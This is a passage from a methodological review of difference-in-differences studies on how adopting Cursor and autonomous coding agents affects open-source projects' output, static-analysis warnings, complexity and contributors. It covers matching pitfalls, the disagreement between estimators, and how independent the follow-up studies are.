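All nine normalised differences are acceptable, but only those for forks and releases are good. Adopters average three times as many stars as the controls and still pass, because a few extremely popular projects inflate the standard deviation. The gap of 722 stars is 0.130 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 5,550 stars. When the researchers collected their data, the most popular adopter had 122,280 stars and the median adopter had 51. Adding 51 stars to every adopter would double the median adopter's count but change the normalised difference by less than 0.01. For counts this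 skewed, the test can detect a difference among the most popular projects but can hardly detect one among ordinary projects. Since the study analyses its outcomes in logarithms, a balance table in logarithms would be more informative.

Age is less skewed, and it has the largest imbalance. This imbalance could matter because young projects tend to grow faster in percentage terms. The regression also includes age as a covariate, but that may have little effect. Every repository ages by the same number of days each month, so the constants for repositories and months already absorb age unless the researchers transform it first.

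### Which differences need fixing

Difference-in-differences already removes constant gaps between the groups. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* (Zeldow and Hatfield, 2021) therefore defines a confounder more narrowly than usual. The variable must either change differently in the two groups or have an effect on the outcome that changes over time.

Matching can account for a project's main programming language, which rarely changes but may affect how quickly the project gains warnings. Of the 806 adopters, 366 mainly use TypeScript. If TypeScript projects gain warnings at a different rate from C projects, warning counts in a control group with few TypeScript projects would diverge from the adopters' counts even if Cursor had no effect. Comparing TypeScript adopters only with TypeScript controls removes this source of divergence.

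The number of contributors is harder to account for. Suppose an adopter and its control both have three contributors when the adopter starts using Cursor, and the adopter then gains five more. Matching on the earlier numbers doesn't correct for this later difference, and matching on the later numbers is risky because the agent may have caused some of the change, for instance by making the project attractive to newcomers.

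The most obvious omission from the Cursor matching is code quality. GH Archive records activity, not code, so the researchers matched projects on activity and popularity, without data on past warnings or complexity. Two projects with the same number of pull requests can have very different code, and their warnings can be growing at different rates. Running SonarQube on 800,000 repositories would be a huge job, but researchers could run it on a few dozen of the nearest candidates for each adopter and choose from those, though it isn't obvious that they should.

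### How matching can create an effect

Suppose the agent has no effect, and every adopter normally has 120 warnings while every never-adopter normally has 100. In any month, a repository is equally likely to have its normal number, 20 more or 20 fewer. Without matching, adopters average 120 and controls average 100 both before and after adoption, so difference-in-differences correctly gives zero.

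Now match on the number of warnings in the month before adoption:

| Adopters that month | Controls with the same number |
|---|---|
| 100 (an unusually good month) | 100 (a normal month) |
| 120 (a normal month) | 120 (an unusually bad month) |
| 140 (an unusually bad month) | none |

The matched groups look identical, with an average of 110 warnings each. The next month, the adopters return to their normal average of 120 and the controls to their normal average of 100. The adopters have gained 10 warnings and the controls have lost 10, so the estimated effect is 20 warnings, although the true effect is zero.

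Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield showed in 2018 that it can bias a difference-in-differences estimate that would have been correct without matching. In *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019), Illenberger, Small and Shaw found in simulations that it can also increase the rate of false positives, and they offer a correction for checking how much results depend on it. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) reports another simulation, in which matching on past outcomes produced more bias than not matching.

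The matched groups in the example would also look similar on a plot of the month before adoption, because the researcher chose them to be equal in that month. Lindner and McConnell warn in *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) that a test for parallel trends on a matched sample does not reliably distinguish successful matching from unsuccessful matching. They recommend reporting the estimates with and without matching. For the Cursor study, this concern applies more to commits than to warnings. GH Archive's event counts are closely related to commits, so matching on them makes the groups' earlier commits more similar. Matching does not directly do this for warnings, so a flat pre-trend in warnings is more reassuring.

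### When matching on past outcomes helps

Matching does better when the groups were already diverging. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) works out the trade-off for a model in which a hidden, stable trait affects the outcome. For repositories, this could be a team's ambition. The trade-off depends on reliability, the share of the variation in past outcomes among otherwise similar controls that comes from the trait rather than noise. Projects with equal numbers of past warnings are probably equally ambitious if reliability is high, but if it is low, their counts may be equal only because some had a good or bad month, as in the example above, where reliability is zero.

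Suppose greater ambition gives adopters 100 more warnings than controls before adoption. Afterwards, without any effect from the agent, the gap either stays at 100 or grows to 150. Unmatched difference-in-differences wrongly attributes the growth in the gap to the agent, which is 0 or 50 warnings. Matching on past warnings leaves a false effect of

(gap after adoption) × (1 − reliability).

Reliability rises when researchers match on more months, because noise averages out. Starting from 0.5 for one month, the formulas give:

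| Months matched on | Reliability | False effect if the gap stays at 100 | False effect if the gap grows to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25 | 38 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 14 | 21 |

If the gap is constant, matching on past outcomes always makes the estimate worse. If the gap is growing, matching on one month of outcomes makes the estimate worse, two months make no difference, and three or more improve it. In general, matching reduces bias when reliability exceeds 1 − |1 − s|, where s is the trait's effect before adoption divided by its effect afterwards. For the growing gap, s is 100/150, so the threshold is 0.67. The table assumes that each month's noise is independent. Stray warnings often stay in a project for months, so six months of data would improve reliability by less than the table shows.

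Ham and Miratrix applied their approach to a study of Missouri schools whose principals left. Maths results in those schools were probably falling before the principals left, so ordinary controls would have made the departures look more harmful than they were. They concluded that matching on the schools' characteristics and six earlier results probably reduced this bias.

Code measures may suit this kind of matching well. Larsen and Moghaddam found that 97.9% of the variation in their measure of architectural problems was between repositories rather than from month to month. If reliability were that high for warnings, matching on them would reduce bias whenever the trait's effect changed by more than about 2%. But variation between repositories includes differences in size and age that are unrelated to ambition, so the true reliability is probably lower.

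Whether matching helps also depends on the reason for adopting. Melissa Garrido, a health-policy researcher, explains how Daw and Hatfield reconciled their result with simulations by Andrew Ryan in which matching helped. If both groups come from the same population and a temporary change triggers the treatment, matching selects controls with the same change, and both groups return to normal together. If the groups come from different populations, they return to different averages.

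Developers may try Cursor during a temporary busy spell, in which case matching on six months of activity finds controls in a similar spell. Or adopters may be persistently busier projects, in which case some of their matches are normally calmer projects in an unusually busy half-year. Those controls would later slow down, making it look as if Cursor had increased the adopters' activity. It would probably look as if Cursor had increased warnings too, since more code tends to bring more warnings. Using six months of data and the cumulative history reduces this bias, but by an unknown amount.

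Researchers who can't tell which situation they are in could follow Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*. They compare matching, difference-in-differences and a hybrid of the two. Each design relies on a different assumption, none of which implies another, and in job-training and education data the choice of design sometimes reversed the sign of the estimate. If treated units would have had lower outcomes even without treatment, and untreated outcomes don't evolve explosively, the hybrid estimate lies between the other two. It therefore has the smallest worst-case error, and Park and Sasaki recommend reporting it as the headline result with the others as bounds. Cursor adopters were busier than controls, but the same argument works with the sign of the outcome reversed, which reverses the order of the estimates and leaves the hybrid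 in the middle. However, the simple version of the result applies to matching on the outcome's past values, so it gives limited reassurance about warnings, which He et al. did not match on.

### Shared controls and thin pools

If every adopter in the Cursor study received three controls, the average control was matched to 1.75 adopters. In principle, a control matched to five adopters should count five times. The regression that He and colleagues describe does not weight controls this way, so the projects that resemble the hardest-to-match adopters get too little weight. Weighting would fix that, but one control with an unusual history would then affect five comparisons.

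Discarding candidates also costs precision. Ge and Ham (2025), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, show that matching on characteristics such as age is not always worthwhile once researchers consider variance as well as bias, because it shrinks the sample. In a simple comparison of two groups with equal spread, the variance is proportional to

1/(number of adopters) + 1/(number of controls).

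With 801 adopters and 1,172 controls, the standard error is about 30% larger than it would be with unlimited controls. That loss of precision is reasonable in exchange for a better comparison.

Close matches are harder to find in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), which applies the same matching to agents that submit their own pull requests. The AUC values are 0.92 to 0.99, so few candidates resemble the adopters. The study also separates projects that had already used an AI code editor from those that had not. Checking every candidate for earlier use was impractical, so the researchers matched first and then discarded controls whose earlier use differed from the adopters'. This left 401 adopters and 606 controls for projects with no earlier use. For projects with earlier use, it left 117 adopters and 73 controls, although the method allows up to three controls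 per adopter.

By the same simple formula, the standard error for the 117 adopters is about 60% larger than it would be with unlimited controls, and the 73 controls contribute more of the variance than the adopters. Discarding controls after matching can also leave an adopter with only its second- or third-best match, or with none of its own. Agarwal and colleagues found isolated significant differences in warnings and complexity before adoption, which they call concerning. It would be better to first find the candidates with earlier AI use, perhaps by checking a few hundred of the nearest ones for each adopter, and then match within that group.

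## What did the study of Cursor adoption find, and do its estimators agree?

He et al. report that adopting Cursor raised static-analysis warnings by about 30% and cognitive complexity by about 42%, while output rose for only two months. These figures come from the imputation estimator. On the same data, the cohort-by-month estimator gives decreases in both warnings and complexity, neither statistically significant. The abstract mentions only the increases, and the disagreement appears in an appendix.

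### How projects entered the study

Cursor is a code editor based on VS Code, with a built-in agent. Developers can give the agent standing instructions in a configuration file such as `.cursorrules`. If they commit that file, the project's public history shows the date. In March 2025 the researchers searched GitHub for these files and found 23,308 of them in 3,306 repositories. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they kept splitting each search by file size until every part fell below the limit. They then kept only repositories with at least ten stars, to exclude coursework, toy projects and spam, which left 806 adopters.

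Cursor adoption sped up over the period. Only 24 of the 806 projects adopted it in August 2024, compared with 262 in March 2025, and 554 adopted it in the first three months of 2025. The data end in August 2025, so those 554 projects have six to eight months of data from adoption onwards. Any findings about later months come from the minority that adopted before 2025.

A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much the team used it. He and colleagues therefore call their estimates intent-to-treat effects, a term from clinical trials for results that count everyone assigned to a treatment, including people who stopped taking it. Some early adopters also had no agent at first, because Cursor released its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. The earlier Composer feature edited files but could not work through a task on its own.

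### The main estimates

The researchers measured two kinds of outcome each month. Commits and lines added stand for velocity, and warnings, duplicated-line density and complexity stand for quality. These are the imputation estimates, in logarithms and as percentages, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors:

| Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Change | 95% interval |
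|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.0260 (0.0429) | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | 0.2514 (0.1063) | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings | 0.2644 (0.0511) | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Duplicated-line density | 0.0679 (0.0448) | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Complexity | 0.3481 (0.0538) | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

The estimates for warnings and complexity are more than five standard errors from zero, so if the model is right, chance alone explains them poorly. The estimate for lines added is much less certain. Duplication did not rise significantly, but the interval includes increases of up to 17%. An increase of 17% would be a small change for most projects, since a density of 3% would become 3.5%.

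### A burst of output, then a lasting rise in warnings

The effect on how much code the projects produced changed sharply over time, which the averages don't show. In the first month, commits rose by 55.4% and lines added by 281.3%, nearly four times the predicted amount. In the second month, the increases were 14.5% and 48.4%, and no later month shows a significant gain. Warnings and complexity, however, stayed above their predicted levels after the burst of output ended.

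The first month accounts for nearly all of the average 28.6% increase in lines added. The average covers 4,481 adopter-months, of which at most 801 are first months. The first-month increase of 281.3% is 1.34 in logarithms, so first months contribute up to 801 × 1.34 / 4,481 = 0.24 of the overall log average of 0.25. Once the second month's gain is also counted, the later months must average about zero or slightly less, so 28.6% is not the ongoing benefit of Cursor.

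Some of that first-month jump may also come from how the study dates adoption. An adoption month always contains at least one commit, the one that added the configuration file, whereas other months can be empty. In the main panel, 5,624 of the 21,699 rows have no commits. If the researchers added 1 to every count before taking logarithms, as is common, a project that adds 1,000 lines in nine months out of ten and nothing in the tenth would appear to double its output in the adoption month, even if Cursor had no effect. The jump remains when the researchers drop all months without commits, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but it makes 281.3% an unreliable estimate of Cursor's effect.

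He et al. offer two possible reasons why the gain faded. The first is that accumulated technical debt may have slowed later work. They tested this with a separate model and estimated that warnings would have to rise about fivefold, or complexity about threefold, to cancel the gain, which they consider unlikely. They find it more plausible that many developers were excited at first, became frustrated when the agent struggled with harder tasks, and then used it less or stopped using it.

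### Heavy users, active months and other AI tools

If Cursor caused the rise in warnings, projects that used it more should show a larger rise. The researchers tested this on two subsets of the data. One included only the 379 adopters where people who had edited Cursor's configuration files made at least 80% of all commits. The other included all adopters, but only the months after adoption in which somebody changed a configuration file, which left 1,569 of the 4,481 adopter-months. The effects on warnings and complexity were generally larger in both subsets. In the months with configuration changes, the gain in output also lasted, which the researchers take as a sign that it disappeared elsewhere partly because some projects stopped using Cursor.

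A real effect of Cursor could explain both results, but so could other factors. A project where Cursor's users make 80% of the commits often has only one or two active developers, and small projects can grow quickly in percentage terms. Months with configuration changes always have some activity, because changing the file requires a commit. Comparing them with all the controls' months, including the quiet ones, would show higher output even if Cursor had no effect.

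To check whether inactivity among adopters or controls explained the results, He et al. repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten. The main findings held, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The researchers expected smaller effects because the same percentage increase requires more code in a larger, busier project.

The researchers also checked for other AI tools and found possible traces of them in 382 adopters, including 345 with signs of GitHub Copilot and 63 with signs of Claude Code. They deliberately used broad criteria, counting even a VS Code settings folder as a possible sign of Copilot. Effects were somewhat weaker in this group and stronger in the 419 projects that showed traces of Cursor only, as expected if projects that already used AI had less to gain or lose from adding Cursor. The 2025 preprint reports that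 excluding the months after June 2025, when OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code were spreading quickly, changed the results little.

The results had the same direction in JavaScript/TypeScript, Python and Go, the languages with enough projects to analyse. The quality effects were strongest in Go, but only 35 adopters used that language, and the researchers suspect that the Go projects differed in other ways, such as being larger. The results were also qualitatively the same for projects that adopted Cursor before and after the release of agent mode, though the estimated effects on warnings and complexity were slightly weaker in the later group. This could reflect better models or a different mix of projects. Many early adopters probably switched to the agent later, so this comparison cannot isolate the agent's effect.

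These checks all change the sample but keep the imputation estimator. They can show whether dormant projects or rival tools produced the result, but any problem with the estimator itself would affect them all.

### What the other estimators give

The appendix compares all three estimators on the full sample:

| Outcome | Imputation | Two-way fixed effects | Cohort-by-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | +17.8%* | −0.7% |
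| Lines added | +28.6%* | +82.7%* | +53.6%* |
| Warnings | +30.3%* | +18.5%* | −10.5% |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% | +1.6% | −0.3% |
| Complexity | +41.6%* | +26.0%* | −3.8% |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

Lines added rise significantly under every method. The monthly patterns are similar, but the size of the increase varies a lot, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to how each method averages the months.

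Two-way fixed effects regression gives too little weight to effects long after adoption, so it should overstate an effect that fades and understate one that grows. As expected, it gives larger estimates than imputation for output, where the effect faded, and smaller estimates for warnings and complexity, where the effects may have accumulated.

The cohort-by-month results are a bigger problem because this method also avoids forbidden comparisons. Its 95% interval runs from −30% to +14% for warnings and from −23% to +20% for complexity. These intervals are consistent with a modest increase, a modest decrease or no change, but they exclude the imputation estimates of +30.3% for warnings and +41.6% for complexity.

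Two-way fixed effects and imputation share several choices, so their results should not be counted as two independent findings against the third estimator's. Both pool all the cohorts in one regression, use each project's whole history before adoption as the baseline, and adjust for covariates measured after adoption. If one of those choices caused a bias, it could affect both results.

### Small cohorts do not account for the gap

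He and colleagues suggest first that the cohort-by-month method lacked statistical power, because 11 of the 14 cohorts have fewer than 100 adopters and six have four or fewer. Code measures are also noisy. The method's standard error for warnings is 0.1254, about two and a half times as large as under imputation.

Low power can explain why an estimate is not significant. It is a weaker explanation for two estimates this far apart. In logarithms, the estimates for warnings differ by

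0.2644 − (−0.1108) = 0.3752.

Both estimates come from the same repositories, so their errors are probably correlated, but the appendix does not give the correlation. Whatever it is, the standard error of the difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors, which is 0.0511 + 0.1254 = 0.1765. The gap is therefore at least 2.1 standard errors. For complexity, it is at least 2.3 (0.3868/0.1674). Both exceed the usual threshold of 1.96.

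This calculation relies on the published standard errors, which may be too small when cohorts contain only a few projects, but the tiny cohorts have little influence on the overall average. The three cohorts with more than 100 adopters contain 69% of the adopters and would supply about 58% of the adopter-months if no rows were missing. Noise probably contributes to the disagreement, but the two methods also seem to estimate different quantities.

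### What happens when a model controls for a consequence of adoption

He and colleagues' other explanation is that the methods treat covariates differently. The cohort-by-month model uses only covariate values from before adoption, while imputation and two-way fixed effects use values from every month. If a project gains five contributors after adopting Cursor, for unrelated reasons, only the methods that use monthly values can account for the extra warnings those contributors bring.

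The trouble is that an agent can change some of these variables, lines of code above all. The example from the first section, where the true effect was 54 warnings, shows what happens then. Suppose that untreated projects have 20 warnings per 1,000 lines:

| | Lines of code | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter before adoption | 10,000 | 200 |
| Adopter afterwards, without the agent | 11,800 | 236 |
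| Adopter afterwards, with the agent | 14,000 | 290 |
| Untreated project of the same final size | 14,000 | 280 |

A model that controls for current size compares the adopter with an untreated project of 14,000 lines and gives an effect of 290 − 280 = 10 warnings. The agent's 2,200 extra lines brought another 44 warnings, which the model treats as if the project would have had them anyway.

The general formula is short. In logarithms, let θ be the agent's effect on warnings at a given size, δ its effect on size, and γ the increase in warnings that comes with an increase in size. Then

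total effect = θ + γδ,

and controlling for current size leaves only θ. Someone who wants to know whether agents write worse code per line might prefer θ. A maintainer who has to deal with all the warnings needs the total.

Even θ is hard to estimate this way. The model estimates γ from untreated projects, whose code grows for other reasons. They may have copied in an outside library, for example, or gained an experienced developer who writes careful code. If untreated projects of 14,000 lines have only 260 warnings because good developers built them, the estimated effect in the example rises from 10 to 30, although the agent's code is the same. Controlling for a consequence of adoption can therefore raise or lower an estimate.

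In *Modern Approaches to Difference-in-Differences*, Callaway separates covariates that vary over time (X₁ before treatment and X₂ after it) from fixed covariates, Z. For lines of code, the ideal control would be the value X₂ would have had without the agent, which is 11,800 in the example. Nobody observes that value for an adopter, so researchers have to choose between controlling for X₁, which misses later changes that would have happened anyway, and controlling for the observed X₂, which removes part of the agent's effect. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no clear consensus on when time-varying covariates help.

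### The covariate explanation points the wrong way

In the study, the cohort-by-month estimate is negative and smaller than the imputation estimate. If the imputation model controlled for lines of code, and Cursor increased them, the cohort-by-month estimate should be larger, because only it would include the warnings that came with the extra code.

Lines of code could explain the gap in the observed direction only if adopters' codebases shrank relative to the controls'. In a separate model in the study, described below, a 1% larger codebase goes with about 0.85% more warnings. By that rough guide, the adopters' codebases would have had to become about a third smaller relative to the controls' after adoption to produce a gap of 0.3752. That is hard to believe, since the adopters were adding more lines. Contributors, stars and issues could explain some of the gap, but He and colleagues found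 that codebase growth was a major determinant of both quality measures and accounted for most of their variation.

It is unclear what the +30.3% measures, because the available documentation doesn't establish whether the estimate controls for lines of code. The paper lists lines of code among the controls for its models without specifying which outcomes' models include it. The description in *Replication Package for "Speed at the Cost of Quality"* identifies DiffInDiffBorusyak as the notebook for the main results and DiffInDiffAll as the one that compares estimators, but it does not give the covariates in each formula.

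The study's other results can be read as evidence that the +30.3% estimate for warnings did not hold size constant. The separate model predicts each month's warnings from the previous month's warnings, the lines added, the size of the codebase and whether the project had adopted Cursor. With size controlled, the coefficient for Cursor is −0.011 for warnings (standard error 0.033), which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.086 for complexity, an increase of 9.0%. He and colleagues conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from projects producing more code, which makes sense if the +30.3% includes the effect of extra code.

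If the imputation model did control for lines of code, the +30.3% is the increase in warnings at a given codebase size. The total increase would then probably be larger. With γ = 0.85, a codebase made 10% larger by the agent would bring it to about 41%. The +30.3% would also conflict with the separate model's estimate of about zero, although the two models aren't directly comparable. The separate model also holds last month's warnings fixed, so its coefficient describes a new change rather than the accumulated gap. Still, the paper's list of covariates is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the result.

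### Missing rows and different baselines

Nearly half of the panel's possible rows are missing, so how each method handles gaps may also matter. Imputation can use an adopter's later month if the project has at least one untreated row to set its baseline. The basic panel version of the cohort-by-month formula requires rows in both the specific baseline month and the later month. Some analysts also drop every repository with an incomplete history before applying it. In this sample, that would remove every project created after the panel begins in January 2024 and leave an older group of adopters.

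Missing rows can also change the weights. Suppose 100 projects adopt together, all have data in the first month, and only 50 have data five months later. Weighting every adopter-month equally gives the later month half as much influence as the first, while weighting by the cohort's original size gives both months the same influence. According to *How csdid compares with other DiD Stata commands*, software for the two methods generally estimates different quantities when the data are repeated cross-sections, but the results are comparable if every period has the same number of observations. The same condition applies to unbalanced panels.

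However, new weights could not turn a set of positive monthly effects into a negative average. For weighting alone to change the sign, some cohorts or months would need to have clearly negative effects. Changing which projects enter the calculation could change the estimate more, and so could the choice of baseline, since imputation picks up more of any divergence that began before adoption.

Anyone could use the public data to narrow down why the estimates differ. The most useful comparison would apply both estimators to the same repositories and months, first without covariates and then with only covariates measured before adoption. In the imputation model, each of those covariates would need a separate coefficient for every month, because the constant for each repository absorbs anything that does not change over time. If the estimates then agreed, the covariates or the sample would explain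 the original difference. Any remaining difference would more likely come from the baseline.

### The case for imputation

He et al. give three reasons for using imputation in the main paper. It avoids the bias of two-way fixed effects while pooling the data for greater precision, it passes the pre-trend tests for every outcome, and its monthly estimates show a sustained rise in warnings and complexity.

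The imputation estimator's precision is a good reason to prefer it, provided that its assumptions hold. The pre-trend tests do not help to choose between imputation and the cohort-by-month method, since both pass. Only the two-way fixed effects model for complexity fails. The sustained rise does not help either, because it comes from the imputation estimator itself, and the appendix reports that the monthly quality estimates vary considerably between methods.

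The researchers say they cannot resolve the disagreement and ask readers to interpret the quality findings with caution, which is fair given their evidence. There is good evidence that output jumped briefly around the time of adoption. But the estimates of +30.3% for warnings and +41.6% for complexity depend on the choice of estimator, so anyone who cites them should also give the −10.5% and −3.8%.

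### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

The main estimates changed little between the preprint and the published version. The 2025 preprint counts 807 adopters and reports increases of 29.7% in warnings and 40.7% in complexity. The description of the other estimators' results changed much more. In the preprint, He and colleagues state that the effects had consistent directions across all three methods, and refer readers to the replication package for the results. The published appendix reports the negative cohort-by-month estimates. An earlier specification may have produced different results, since He and colleagues mark an older notebook for that estimator as deprecated in the package.

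The discussion in both versions puts the average increase in complexity at 25.1% and cites the table of main estimates. But that table implies 40.7% in the preprint and gives 41.6% in the published paper. The closest figure in the published appendix is 26.0%, from two-way fixed effects. The 25.1% is probably left over from an earlier draft.

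## Do later studies of the same design agree?

The Cursor study could not resolve the disagreement between its estimators, so results from other projects matter a good deal. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same design to a newer kind of agent and also found more warnings and higher complexity. A larger team then split those results by whether each project had given its AI tools written instructions. Both analyses support the Cursor findings, but they share a dataset, and each has three authors in common with the Cursor study.

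### Agents that submit their own pull requests

Agarwal and colleagues studied agents such as Devin and OpenAI's Codex. They dated adoption from the first pull request that an agent wrote, which they recognised from clues such as the branch name or the author's login. This is better evidence of use than a configuration file, because the agent has produced code. But it provides little evidence about agents that commit directly. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that a search of pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits reveal Claude Code. It also found that Codex wrote 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, the dataset that Agarwal and colleagues used.

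These are the estimates for projects without and with earlier use of an AI code editor:

| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters / controls | 401 / 606 | 117 / 73 |
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% |
| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% |
| Complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

The 19.0% rise in warnings is larger than the 17.7% beside it but is not statistically significant, because the second group is much smaller. By the simple variance formula for two groups, its standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large as the first group's. A 95% interval around +19.0% (0.174 in logarithms) that includes zero must also reach at least 0.348, or +42%. The second column therefore cannot show whether earlier use of AI makes the loss of quality larger or smaller.

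It also estimates a different effect, that of adding an agent to projects that already contained code written with an AI editor. The estimate is right only if any continuing effect of the editor is the same in adopters and controls. Support for this assumption is weak, because there are only 73 controls and the two groups had already diverged somewhat before adoption.

The paper's abstract reports overall increases of roughly 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity. These figures match the unweighted averages of the two columns, which count the group of 117 projects as much as the group of 401. Weighting by the number of adopters would put the complexity increase at about 37%. The first column has the best-supported figures.

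The way adopters were selected may have inflated the rise in commits. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed the panel, every adopter had at least ten agent-written pull requests by the end of November 2025. The Cursor study kept projects that tried the tool once and gave up, but this panel apparently leaves them out. Adopters must therefore have been active after adoption, while the controls, which have no agent-written pull requests, did not have to meet the same requirement. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole 36.3% rise, since the 117 adopters that had used an AI editor also met the requirement and show almost no increase in commits.

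### Projects with and without instructions for the AI

Many teams commit files of instructions for AI agents working in their project. The instructions might require an agent to use named constants, for example, or to run a checker before it reports that a task is done. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues built a classifier that looks for such files and sorts projects into four levels, from no AI configuration to workflows that coordinate several agents. The classifier's level matched the hand-assigned one for 34 of the 35 projects in a sample labelled by three people.

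The researchers could still trace 509 of the 518 adopters. They based their main comparison on the 396 where the agent was the first AI tool, because only 22 of the others had no configuration. These are their estimates, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors:

| Outcome | No instructions (214 projects) | Instructions (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% (21% to 92%) | +26.7% (9% to 47%) |
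| Warnings | +24.1% (7% to 44%) | +14.0% (0% to 30%) |
| Duplicated-line density | +15.4% (0% to 33%) | +14.2% (4% to 26%) |
| Commits | +37.6% (19% to 59%) | +27.5% (12% to 45%) |
| Lines added | +48.1% (2% to 115%) | +68.7% (30% to 119%) |

Complexity rose about twice as much in projects without instructions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues advise teams to commit a rules file and a coding-standards document early on, but they also call their results hypothesis-generating. The results don't establish that written rules halve the increase in complexity.

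For a start, the gap could be chance. In logarithms, the two complexity estimates are 0.423 (standard error 0.118) and 0.236 (0.077). They differ by 0.187, and if their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.118² + 0.077²) = 0.141.

The gap is then 1.3 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Both groups share controls, so their errors are correlated and the difference is somewhat more precise, but a rough adjustment for this raises the figure to about 1.5. For warnings, the gap is at most about 1 standard error. Complexity clearly rose in each group, but the data are compatible with the same rise in both.

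The timing is a more basic problem. The researchers recorded which projects had instructions in November 2025, at the end of the study period. Only about seven of the 182 projects with instructions (3.8%) had committed any before the month they adopted the agent. The other 175 or so added them in that month or later, sometimes after much of the code that the study measures had already been written, so the instructions could not have improved that code.

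The researchers defend the late date by pointing out that in a separate sample of company projects, teams never modified 73.8% of these files after committing them. This shows that the files last once they exist, but they could still have been added after the agent arrived.

Sorting projects by something that happened after adoption can also create a gap by itself. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams probably wrote instructions because the agent was causing problems, in which case the true benefit of instructions would be larger than the gap suggests. But the bias could just as easily run the other way. Teams that find the agent useful have a reason to write instructions for it, while teams that get poor results may give up and never write any. The group with instructions would then contain more of the successes, even if no agent ever read them.

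The median project with instructions also had more pull requests (389 against 87) and more stars (174 against 55) than the median project without. Busier projects are probably larger, so the same amount of new code is a smaller percentage increase. The researchers acknowledge that teams with instructions may also review more strictly or pay for better models.

The other results also give no clear evidence that the instructions made the difference. Rules about reusing code should reduce duplication, yet duplication rose almost equally in both groups. Warnings in projects without instructions already differed from those in the controls before adoption, which further weakens the comparison of warnings. When the researchers added the projects that had used an AI editor first, the gap in warnings nearly disappeared (+23.0% without instructions and +20.0% with them).

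### Costs that fall on people

Warnings and complexity matter mainly because people have to deal with them, so *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) uses a staggered difference-in-differences design to study the people in a project. It covers 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026 and uses an estimator by the economists Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham, which works much like the cohort-by-month method.

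The number of human contributors did not change significantly (estimate 0.014, p = 0.224). If that outcome is in logarithms, as is usual in these studies, the 95% interval runs from about −1% to +4%, so a large drop is very unlikely. But human contributors accounted for a smaller share of the activity, and newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points.

Newcomers' share of pull requests can fall without any newcomers leaving. Suppose a project receives 40 pull requests a month, 10 of them (25%) from newcomers. If an agent adds seven more, the newcomers' share drops to 21.3%, also a fall of 3.7 points, although just as many newcomers take part. Zhang and colleagues found that the share fell immediately after adoption and then stayed at the lower level. That pattern fits a change in the total number of pull requests better than a gradual loss of interest among newcomers.

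Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, looked at the inflow of newcomers directly. They found 1,888 projects that had committed a configuration file for an agent, and based their main analysis on the 603 that had a genuine period before adoption. The inflow did not decline significantly under any of their estimators, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before. Together, the two studies suggest that agents add activity around newcomers without driving them away, at least in established projects.

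The clearest sign of extra work for people is in code review. Zhang and colleagues report that review depth rose by 5.3% (p < 0.001) and conclude that agents shift work from writing code to reviewing it. The underlying estimate is 0.0168, which equals 5.3% only if the starting average was about 0.32. If the unit were comments per pull request, this would be one extra comment for every 60 pull requests, which is little extra work in itself. Total reviewing could still grow considerably if agents also increase the number of pull requests. For example, 20% more pull requests, each with 5.3% more review, would mean 26% more reviewing. However, AI tools now write review comments too, and any included in the measure would raise it without taking anyone's time.

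Deeper review also differs from the interest on technical debt because it adds work when new code is checked, not later. Reviewers who catch problems at that stage may reduce the work needed later.

### How independent the studies are

| Study | Authors shared with the Cursor study | Projects | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | All three | 518 adopters | Output, warnings, complexity |
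| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Three of eight | 509 of the same adopters | The same |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | None | 74 Java adopters | Structural problems |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 11,097 repositories | Contributors, review |
| Xu and colleagues | None | 603 adopters | Newcomers, complexity per function |

Agarwal and colleagues' study shares some authors with the Cursor study and is best seen as an extension of it. Larsen and Moghaddam call it a companion study. It adds information by covering other tools and dating adoption by a different event. But it uses the same matching method, SonarQube measures and imputation estimator, so a flaw in any of these could produce the same error in both studies. Some of the 117 projects that had used an AI editor may also be among the 806 Cursor adopters.

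Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do not further confirm that agents raise complexity, because they reused the same panel and estimator. When the full sample shows an increase, its two parts will also show increases on average.

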